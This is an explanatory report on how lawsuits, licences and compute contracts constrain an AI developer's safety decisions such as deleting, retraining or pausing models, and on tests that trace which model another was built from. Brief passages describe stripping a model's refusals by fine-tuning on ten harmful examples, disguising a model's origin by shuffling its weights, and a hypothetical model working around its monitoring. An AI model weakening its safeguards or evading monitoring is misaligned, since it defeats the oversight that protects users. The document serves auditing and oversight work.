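The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case over pirated books, required Anthropic to destroy files but no models. It pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before fees and costs, and rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The court approved the settlement on 20 July. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site.

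The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic, within 30 days of final judgment, to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them. Anthropic must also certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep copies that it scanned itself, which would complicate an auditor's search because a pirated copy and a scanned copy of the same novel contain nearly the same words. The auditor would need records of where the files came from to tell them apart.

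The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed works, including use for training. They kept any claims about what Anthropic's models produce and about anything the company does after 25 August 2025. The agreement isn't a licence, so it wouldn't protect Anthropic if the company trained a new model on the same books.

One author objected to the settlement and asked that Anthropic's models be deleted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled the objection because deleting the models went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The settlement agreement records Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate datasets was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. An auditor could check that statement against the training configurations.

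Anthropic has since said that it kept the pirated books out by halting a training run in October 2022, removing them and starting again, at a cost of about $5 million. The new run produced Claude 1. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) summarises this account from a filing of 19 August in a suit by Daniel Gilbert, an author who opted out of the settlement. These are the company's claims, not court findings, but they give a rough idea of what a restart cost in 2022. If the example developer had to repeat its whole 90-day run, the rent alone would be $432 million.

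In the same filing, Anthropic said it still uses text from LibGen in a filter that stops its models from reproducing existing works, a use that an auditor could easily miss. An auditor would want to know whether this text is among the copies that Anthropic must destroy. If the 30 days began with the judgment of 20 July, they ended on the day of the filing. The settlement lets Anthropic keep whatever it has a legal duty to preserve, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reports that Gilbert's suit also asks for the destruction of infringing material, so the files may well be evidence. But a duty to keep text as evidence doesn't obviously permit Anthropic to use it in a filter. Because the filter is a safeguard, a developer that deleted its reference text would need a replacement ready.

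### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed from customers' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in a settlement to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

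The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the photos. Under similar wording, the example developer could lose all three versions, including version 2, which was not trained directly on the archive. It would then have no older version to go back to. Unlearning wouldn't help, because an order to delete a model applies to the weights themselves.

The FTC wouldn't normally issue an order over a newspaper licence dispute, since these cases concerned companies that mistreated consumers or misused their personal data. The example developer has more reason to worry about the forum posts its contractor collected, which contain personal details and lack clear permission. None of the three orders involved a language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a company facing the loss of such a model would probably fight much harder.

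### Duties to delete and duties to keep evidence

On 13 May 2025, in the copyright litigation that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The order conflicted with OpenAI's promise to users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's policy already made an exception for legal duties, but many users probably hadn't expected the exception to cover nearly everything.

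OpenAI appealed against the order but complied in the meantime. It put the chats in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open, and barred any use except to meet legal obligations, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order didn't apply to its Enterprise and Edu customers, or to businesses whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their data.

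The two sides later agreed to narrow the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new logs from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep new logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had listed.

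In January 2026, the court upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million user logs. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the court considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected, because this was a small sample, OpenAI would remove identifying details and a protective order covered the evidence. An auditor who needs to see user logs could ask for a similar arrangement. In March, the court told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

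The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI kept everything it should have. In July the newspapers accused it of deleting conversation logs and asked for sanctions (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

A developer can face legal trouble for deleting training data as well as for keeping it, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) points out. In March 2024, OpenAI told the authors suing it that it had destroyed two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which the authors say came from LibGen. Their filing, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025), adds that by OpenAI's account these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. Magistrate Judge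 Ona Wang ruled that the deletion could be evidence of wilful infringement, whereas in *Bartz* keeping a permanent library counted against Anthropic.

The argument in OpenAI's case is about why it deleted the books. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein said that OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about the deletion might be privileged, but that its changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). A developer that deletes data on a schedule it wrote years earlier has much less to explain. The auditor should therefore ask for the schedule, its date and the reason staff recorded for each large deletion.

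Suppose that on 15 April the newspaper group threatens to sue the example developer over royalties. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, even before a judge orders it to. That duty overrides the licence's deadline of 30 April. The *Bartz* agreement includes an exception for legal duties to preserve evidence, and Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) treats the end of those duties as an alternative deadline for destruction. If the archive licence has no such exception, the developer should ask the newspaper group to confirm in writing that the developer may keep a copy.

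One sealed copy is usually enough. The developer can delete the others on time, as long as the sealed copy contains everything in them. The auditor should check the access log to make sure that nobody has trained on the sealed copy. The auditor should also find out who is responsible for deleting it once the dispute ends, because it may otherwise be kept for years.

In a voluntary audit, the auditor's need for evidence doesn't override the developer's duty to delete data. If no lawsuit is in prospect and a newspaper group's licence requires the developer to delete its archive by 30 April, the developer has to do so even if the audit starts in June. The auditor can ask to run the data tests before the deadline, or ask the newspaper group to extend it. If neither works, the hashes and deletion records will show what the developer had, but nobody will be able to search the articles for the source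 of a fault.

A better arrangement is for the newspaper group, or a neutral company, to keep a sealed copy of exactly what the group delivered, and to hold it for three years after the licence ends. The licence would let a court, an auditor or a safety investigator use that copy under supervision, and the developer's hashes would confirm that nobody had changed it. The group gives up very little, since it already owns the archive, though it will probably want the developer to pay for the storage.

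## Checking licensed models and models built on other models

The example developer's register still contains an "unknown". Nobody has worked out what duties the developer still has regarding the two million answers it collected from another company's model, or whether it could train on them again if its account with that company closed.

Developers use other companies' models in three main ways. They download a model's weights and train them further, send requests to a model that runs on its owner's computers, or train their own model on another model's answers.

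| Arrangement | What the auditor reads | Safety decisions most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The licence and use policy for that exact version, any separate commercial agreement, the files' hashes | Withdrawing, deleting, retraining |
| A model behind its owner's service | The contract or online terms, especially on notice, suspension, changes of ownership and the retirement of old versions | Delaying, retraining, giving evidence |
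| Training on another model's answers | The terms in force when the developer collected each batch, the account's logs, any written consent | Deleting, retraining |

### What the Llama and Kimi licences require

Suppose the example developer plans to build version 4 of its model on downloaded weights. It is choosing between Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Both are *open-weight* models, which means anyone can download them, but their licences limit what people may do with them. The table compares Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) with Moonshot AI's licence for K3.

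| | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | A company needs Meta's permission if its group had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out | A company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months |
| Naming | "Built with Llama" on a website, product or its documentation | "Kimi K3" in the interface of any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
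| Use restrictions | The law and Meta's acceptable use policy | The law |
| Training other models on its answers | Allowed, but the name of any model released must begin with "Llama" | No specific rule |
| Termination | Meta may end the licence for any breach, and the developer must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them | No termination clause |

The example developer has revenue of $600 million and sells access to its models online, so it would need the separate agreement with Moonshot. The auditor should read that agreement first, because it may replace much of the public licence.

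The two size limits also apply at different times. Meta counts users once, in the month before the release, so the limit doesn't apply to a company that grows past it later. (Each version has its own date. Llama 3.2 has the same limit, tied to the day that version came out.) Moonshot's limit can apply at any point, and it includes the revenue of affiliated companies. A start-up that built its product on K3 could therefore cross the limit because a larger company bought it. It would then have to stop using K3 commercially until Moonshot agreed terms, which would put it in a very weak negotiating position.

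Licences can also become stricter between versions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only a naming requirement to a standard permissive licence, and that the $20 million rule is new in K3. A developer that plans to move to a newer version for safety reasons should check that the new licence allows the move.

Meta's termination clause could affect a safety decision more directly. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids developers to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI systems. Suppose staff at the example developer find that version 4, built on Llama 4, gives dangerous medical advice, and managers wait two months before telling anyone. Meta could treat this as a breach and end the licence, and the clause provides no period for putting the breach right. The rule gives managers a good reason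 to tell users quickly. But if Meta did end the licence, the developer would have to delete the base model, and investigators need that model to find out whether the fault came from Meta's training or the developer's own.

Under the same policy, companies based mainly in the European Union get no licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A developer that moved its headquarters there might therefore lose a licence it had relied on.

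Use restrictions like Meta's often disappear further down the chain. Jewitt and colleagues found that licences written specially for AI models survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

### Cursor's use of Kimi

Outsiders can struggle to tell which licence applies, or even which model a company started from. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, released its own model, Composer 2, in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

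Some users asked why Cursor hadn't displayed Kimi's name, which the public licence requires large products to do. Moonshot backed Cursor's account and said Cursor had used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. The terms of that partnership may differ from the public licence, so the omission doesn't prove a breach. An auditor inside Cursor could read the agreement with Fireworks and check the training configuration to see which weights the run started from.

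### Losing access when a company changes hands

Cursor also offers its users other companies' models, and in 2026 it learned that it would lose OpenAI's. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, in August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that, because of its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a *change of control*, meaning a sale or takeover of one of the parties.

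OpenAI said the 76 days between the notice and the shutoff date was the longest notice its contract allowed. It also withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). The same article notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those the provider cuts off. In June 2025 Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, another coding company, when it emerged that OpenAI planned to buy it.

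Cursor can offer its users other models, including its own, but a developer that uses an outside model as a safeguard may find it harder to replace. Suppose the example developer screens every user request for danger with another company's model, and the owner gives 76 days' notice that it will end access. If staff need 100 days to choose a replacement, adjust it and repeat the safety tests, the developer will have to run without a tested screen for 24 days or take its product offline. The auditor should compare the notice period with the time a replacement would take, and ask whether staff have ever tried one. Many service contracts also let the owner suspend an account immediately if it suspects a breach, so the developer may get no notice.

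Service terms can also hinder safety testing. Many forbid customers to bypass the model's safeguards, which some safety tests try to do. The developer should get written permission from the owner before an evaluator runs such tests through its account. The auditor should also check how long the owner keeps old versions running, since nobody can repeat a test on a retired version.

Downloaded weights avoid most of these problems, but developers still depend on a site to host them. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the site that hosts Kimi K3. The purchase doesn't give Nvidia any rights in models that other companies upload, so Kimi's licence stays the same. Nvidia could still change the site's rules or remove files, although it has promised to keep the site open. If the licence allows it, a developer that relies on a downloaded model should keep its own copy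 and a record of the hashes. If the example developer's rented accelerators are Nvidia's, the auditor should also rate the site and the chips jointly.

### Limits on training with another model's answers

A supplier may let a developer use its model but not train another model on its answers. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have for years barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023 banned using the model or its answers to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and models derived from it. The Llama 4 licence has no such ban, so a company can train a rival on Llama 4's answers if it puts "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

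MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a similar naming rule. It covers training with the "Model Materials" but doesn't list the model's answers separately, so the auditor would have to check how the licence defines those materials.

Kimi K3's licence has no rule on the model's answers, but it does apply to "derivative works" of the model, which it doesn't define. When the K2 licence came out, *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Duan, 2025) asked whether cleaning a dataset with Kimi and then training a different model on it would trigger the naming duty. The wording doesn't settle this. The question matters in practice because developers often use small models to clean data, as the example developer did when it removed weapons instructions from its training text.

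The auditor should find out which terms applied to each of the example developer's two million answers, because the owner has changed its online terms twice. Suppose the account's logs show that the developer collected 1.2 million answers under the original terms, 500,000 under the second version and 300,000 under the third, which added a ban on training competing models. The developer may have to remove the last 300,000. The developer should also check whether the third version is written to cover answers collected earlier.

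The question in the register is still unresolved, because all three versions permit training only "while the account is open". The developer could argue that this phrase limits when it may collect answers, while the owner could argue that it rules out any later training, including retraining to fix a fault. The developer should ask the owner to confirm its position in writing now, while the two companies are on good terms. If the owner doesn't reply, the auditor should assume the account could prevent retraining and rate it 2.

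### Comparing models' outputs

The training configuration that names a model's starting weights may be missing or altered. A supplier may claim to have trained a model from scratch but refuse to show any records. In these cases, the auditor can test whether the model resembles an older one more closely than chance would explain.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the ability to send requests to each model. It works like this:

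1. Choose a few thousand random openings of sentences that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model would continue it with "be".
2. Give the same openings to the model under test, the suspected parent and a set of *control models*, which are similar in purpose but certainly not its ancestors.
3. Record the first token that each model produces, and calculate how often the tested model agrees with each of the others.
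4. Check whether it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the auditor uses 1,000 openings, and the tested model agrees with the suspected parent on 420 of them and with the closest control on 310. The shares are μ = 0.42 and μ₁ = 0.31, with an average of p = 0.365. The standard test for a difference between two shares gives

z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/1,000) = 0.11 / 0.0215 ≈ 5.1

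A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. The auditor makes one comparison for each control, so Nikolić and colleagues also tighten the threshold as the number of controls grows. With ten controls and an overall error rate of 5%, the strongest result must have a probability of arising by chance below 0.5%, the next below about 0.56%, and so on.

The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 openings per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents. When the tester only wanted to confirm a suspected parent, almost every positive result was correct.

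Using more openings helps the test find more true parents, but it also makes the test sensitive to small resemblances unrelated to derivation, so a larger share of its positive results are wrong. For example, two medical models trained on much the same textbooks may agree often even if neither company has seen the other's weights.

A poor choice of controls reduces accuracy more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct results fell to 55% among general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied collection. If the auditor tests a coding model against general chatbots, any other coding model will look like its parent. Heavy further training can also hide a real parent, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't test the method against a developer that deliberately disguises its model. Frontier models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, so these figures are only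 a rough guide to the test's accuracy on them.

A model may have several ancestors. Composer 2.5, for example, might descend from both Kimi K2.5 and an unpublished Cursor model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to such cases. Its test finds the candidate closest to the tested model, then repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates to check whether that candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, the test sets it aside as a likely ancestor and repeats the process until no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the test found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. However, it can't find an ancestor that isn't among the candidates, and an auditor is unlikely to have a secret model to include.

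Another approach uses the order in which a model saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests for traces of this order in another model or in text that someone may have generated with it. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should match the order only by chance, and the tests can give an exact probability of a false alarm. However, the maker of the suspected parent model has to provide at least part of its training record, and the tests require either a lot of text or retraining several models.

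### Comparing models' weights

An auditor who has both models' weights can run a stronger test. A model's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them without completely erasing the original pattern. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random numbers.

The method relies on the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. So if two models are unrelated, there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one to resemble unit 5 in the other. The test pairs each unit in the first model with its closest match in the second, then checks whether the matched units tend to be in the same positions. Under standard training methods, the exact probability of getting the result from unrelated models can be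 calculated.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models that share the design of Llama's 7-billion-parameter version. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It worked even on a model built by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2. A simple comparison of the models' outputs did much worse, because the outputs of one Llama 2 descendant differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

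A developer could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units after training, which would defeat the exact test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which matches the units in two different ways and checks whether the matches agree. Shuffling doesn't affect that agreement. The test still detected a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 main processing layers from scratch, and it can show which parts of a model someone has reused. Its probabilities are not exact, but they were as expected on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

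Simpler comparisons are easier to fool. *FNF* (2026) describes developers copying weights into a model of a different shape, which many tests can't compare with the original. It also finds that one widely used similarity score is high even for unrelated models.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei denied it. The group relied mainly on a coarse summary statistic, how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that such statistics can fail in many cases to tell models' origins apart, which weakens the published evidence but doesn't clear Huawei. An auditor inside the company could ask for the earliest saved versions of Pangu. A model trained from scratch predicts text very poorly in its first hours of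 training, whereas one built from Qwen would predict it quite well from the start.

None of these weight tests would detect the example developer's use of another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent, because it starts from its own random numbers. An output test might show a resemblance, but that could also come from the two models learning from similar data. The auditor has to rely on the account's logs and the training files to establish distillation.

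### Safety evidence from the base model's maker

Once the auditor knows which model a developer started from, the auditor next asks how much of the original maker's safety testing still applies. The maker may have spent months on tests that the developer doesn't have the resources to repeat. Some of the results remain useful after further training, but others can become misleading.

| Evidence from the base model's maker | What carries over | What the developer must do |
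|---|---|---|
| Records of the training data | They still describe the base model | Document the data it added |
| A finding that the model can help with a dangerous task | The auditor should assume it still can | Test whether further training made it better at the task |
| A finding that the model can't help with a dangerous task | Very little | Repeat the test |
| The share of harmful requests that the model refuses | Very little | Repeat the test on the finished product, including its instructions and tools |
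| Tests of filters on the maker's own service | Nothing, if the developer runs the weights itself | Build and test its own filters |

Refusals are especially easy to weaken through further training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but less so. A developer may therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident while teaching it something else.

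The auditor should check that the maker tested the same version that the developer downloaded. The maker may test the model on its own service with filters switched on, then publish the weights without the filters. If the maker's report doesn't identify the version tested, the auditor can request external confirmation from the maker. Meta and Moonshot both supply their models "as is" and without warranties, so a developer that wants a right to their safety evidence would have to negotiate for it.

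### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

In the European Union, a company that modifies a general-purpose model may take on some of its maker's legal duties. The AI Act places these duties on the model's *provider*, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a test for when a modifier becomes one. It does so if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model:

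C(modification) > C(original) / 3

Suppose version 4's base model took 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the limit is 8 × 10²⁵. The example developer's 90-day run uses about 10²⁶ operations, which would make the developer a provider. If the run stopped after 45 days, it would have used about 5 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. A developer that can't get the figure from a supplier may therefore cross the limit much sooner, and the example developer would cross the lower one within minutes.

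Cursor's vice-president for developer education, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek. By that figure, Cursor used three times as much computation as went into the base model, which is nine times the limit. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would be its provider.

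A new provider's ordinary duties cover only the modification. It must document the training it added and summarise the data it used, but it needn't reconstruct the original maker's records. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier passes the limit, the modifier must also evaluate the modified model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission's limit measures how much computation a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. Training on Qi and colleagues' ten examples took almost no computation. An auditor should therefore expect a developer to repeat its safety tests after any change to the weights, even one far too small to make the developer a provider.

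## Reading compute contracts for limits on pausing or delaying

Repeating safety tests takes time and accelerators, which the example developer has only for as long as its compute contract allows. The contract consists of a rental agreement, a payment schedule and a later letter. The price in the register was $2 per accelerator-hour, but the payment schedule adds 50 cents for networking and storage. Running 100,000 accelerators for 90 days uses 216 million accelerator-hours, which cost $540 million at $2.50 each.

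### Clauses to look for

A large compute deal may also include a loan, a purchase of shares, and a right for the cloud provider to sell the developer's models. The auditor should ask for the agreements covering all of these, because the clause that makes a pause expensive may be in the loan agreement.

| Clause | How it can limit a safety decision | What the auditor should find out |
|---|---|---|
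| Take-or-pay | The developer pays for reserved hours even if it leaves them idle | Can it use the hours later, or for other work? |
| Minimum spending | The developer must spend a set amount and pay any shortfall | Does the provider measure the shortfall monthly, yearly or at the end? |
| Exclusivity | The developer can't move work to another provider | Is there an exception if the provider has no room? |
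| Suspension by the supplier | The provider can shut off machines in the middle of an investigation | On what grounds, and what happens to stored weights and logs? |
| Financing conditions | A delay can raise the interest rate, hold up the next instalment or trigger repayment | Do the deadlines move if the developer pauses for safety? |
| Rights to the developer's models | A partner may keep selling a model that the developer wants to withdraw | Can the developer order an immediate withdrawal? |
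| Investor consent | An investor can block or slow a decision | Which decisions, and how soon must the investor answer? |

Take-or-pay and minimum spending terms can affect a short pause very differently. The example developer reserved particular hours, so it loses any it doesn't use. If it had instead promised to spend $540 million over a year, it could stop for two weeks in March and catch up in the summer, unless the contract also set monthly minimums.

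A suspension clause can discourage a developer from reporting a problem. Suppose the contract lets the cloud provider suspend any account that threatens its network. When staff at the example developer notice on day 40 that the model is working around its monitoring, they may hesitate to tell the provider. The provider could shut down every machine, including the ones that hold the logs. The auditor should check whether investigators would keep access to stored files during a suspension.

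### The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 study

The best baseline for real contracts is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff used the agency's power to demand documents, so they read terms that outsiders can't see, but they left many details out of the published version. The evidence the companies provided only goes up to September 2024.

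In each partnership, the developer had to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's services. Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The developers could spend the money on training, running models for customers or storage. This flexibility makes a pause easier, since a developer that stops one training run can count other work towards the minimum.

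Some partnerships also had exclusivity terms or *parity* terms, which require the developer to treat its partner at least as well as itself. In at least one case, the developer effectively couldn't release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Suppose the example developer had agreed to this and thought its own monitoring was good enough for a risky model but the cloud provider's wasn't. It couldn't start with a limited release on its own service, and would have to release the model in both places or neither.

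More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work. An auditor should therefore ask whether a developer that withdraws a model can make its partner withdraw it too.

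At least one cloud company had a right to consult with its developer, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Both are weaker than a right of consent, but a duty to give 30 days' notice would still be a problem for a developer that needed to withdraw a model immediately.

A developer can rarely escape a contract's limits quickly by moving to another provider. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the company was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began. Some chips are available from only one cloud company, and a developer that changes chips may have to rewrite its software for the new ones.

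The FTC staff focused mainly on competition, and they warn that terms varied and that other partnerships may differ. So the study is good evidence that these clauses exist, but it doesn't establish that any of them has ever stopped a safety decision.

### OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave

Microsoft's terms have changed since the study. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal on any new capacity. In October 2025 it gave up that right too, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to the companies' announcement that month, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032.

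OpenAI can therefore rent machines elsewhere, which removes one limit on its freedom. But the announcement left open whether OpenAI must pay for services it doesn't use, and whether Microsoft could keep selling a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. An auditor would need the contract and every amendment, including any signed since the announcement.

OpenAI's partnership with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025), but that figure doesn't show what happens if OpenAI wants to slow down. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, announced in 2025 that its contracts with OpenAI had grown to as much as $22.4 billion. According to its March 2025 prospectus, most of its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for the compute they reserve whether or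 not they use it, so OpenAI's contracts probably include such a clause too.

A *prospectus*, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, has to describe the company's main commitments. Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June 2026. OpenAI has since put off its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and no public version of the prospectus had turned up by early December 2026.

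### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, and the company listed its shares in November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at roughly $895.4 billion, and almost all of that money is for computing capacity and related infrastructure. The table combines press accounts of the largest agreements. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which takes them from the filing as amended on 2 November. The end dates, the Broadcom figure and most of the cancellation terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which relays a Reuters report on a September draft. The SpaceX terms are from Infobae's *Anthropic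 pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Whether Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
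| Broadcom-related equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Amazon's contract is also non-cancellable unless Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. These accounts give totals for seven to ten years but leave unclear whether there are also yearly minimums, which would matter much more for a pause of a few weeks or months.

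The amounts can change quickly. Google's minimum was $111.1 billion in the September draft, $114.5 billion in the version that Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* described in late October, and $121.3 billion a week later. An entry in a dependency register should therefore include the date of its source document.

Some of Anthropic's commitments are more flexible. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. But Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, so this flexibility wouldn't help much with a pause next year.

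The exit clause in Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX is of little use for a short pause, because it requires 90 days' notice and Anthropic would then lose the machines. It would suit a company planning a long slowdown. SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, can leave on the same terms. Infobae reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said it would be willing to take the capacity back. An auditor should treat the clause both as a way for Anthropic to stop paying and as a way for a rival to cut off Anthropic's compute.

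The earliest exit dates are uncertain. Infobae calculates that the two agreements could end as early as late April and late June 2027, while Cape Fear Advisors gives early April and the end of May. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so a three- or four-week difference could be worth billions of dollars. An auditor with the contracts could determine the dates by reading the notice clauses.

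Shareholders probably can't veto a pause at Anthropic. Its co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat and can't send an observer. An auditor there should spend more time on the loans and leases.

### What a 14-day pause costs

Suppose the example developer pauses training on day 40 for 14 days. The unused capacity is 100,000 accelerators × 14 days × 24 hours = 33.6 million accelerator-hours, which cost $84 million at $2.50 an hour.

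The developer owes the $84 million whether or not it pauses, so the added cost of pausing comes from losing the use of the hours that money buys. If the training run needs all 90 days, the developer must find another 33.6 million hours to finish it. The provider can't extend the rental, and if another company charges $3 an hour, finishing the run costs $100.8 million. If nobody has enough chips free, the developer has a model with 76 days of training, about 84% of what it planned.

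The developer can reduce the loss by using the machines for something else during the pause. Its contract permits testing, so the safety team could use them to reproduce the fault and rerun old evaluations. Write h for the number of hours, v for the value of an hour in the training run and u for its value in the best other use that the contract allows. The pause costs

h × (v − u)

With v at $3 and u at $1, that is 33.6 million × $2 = $67.2 million.

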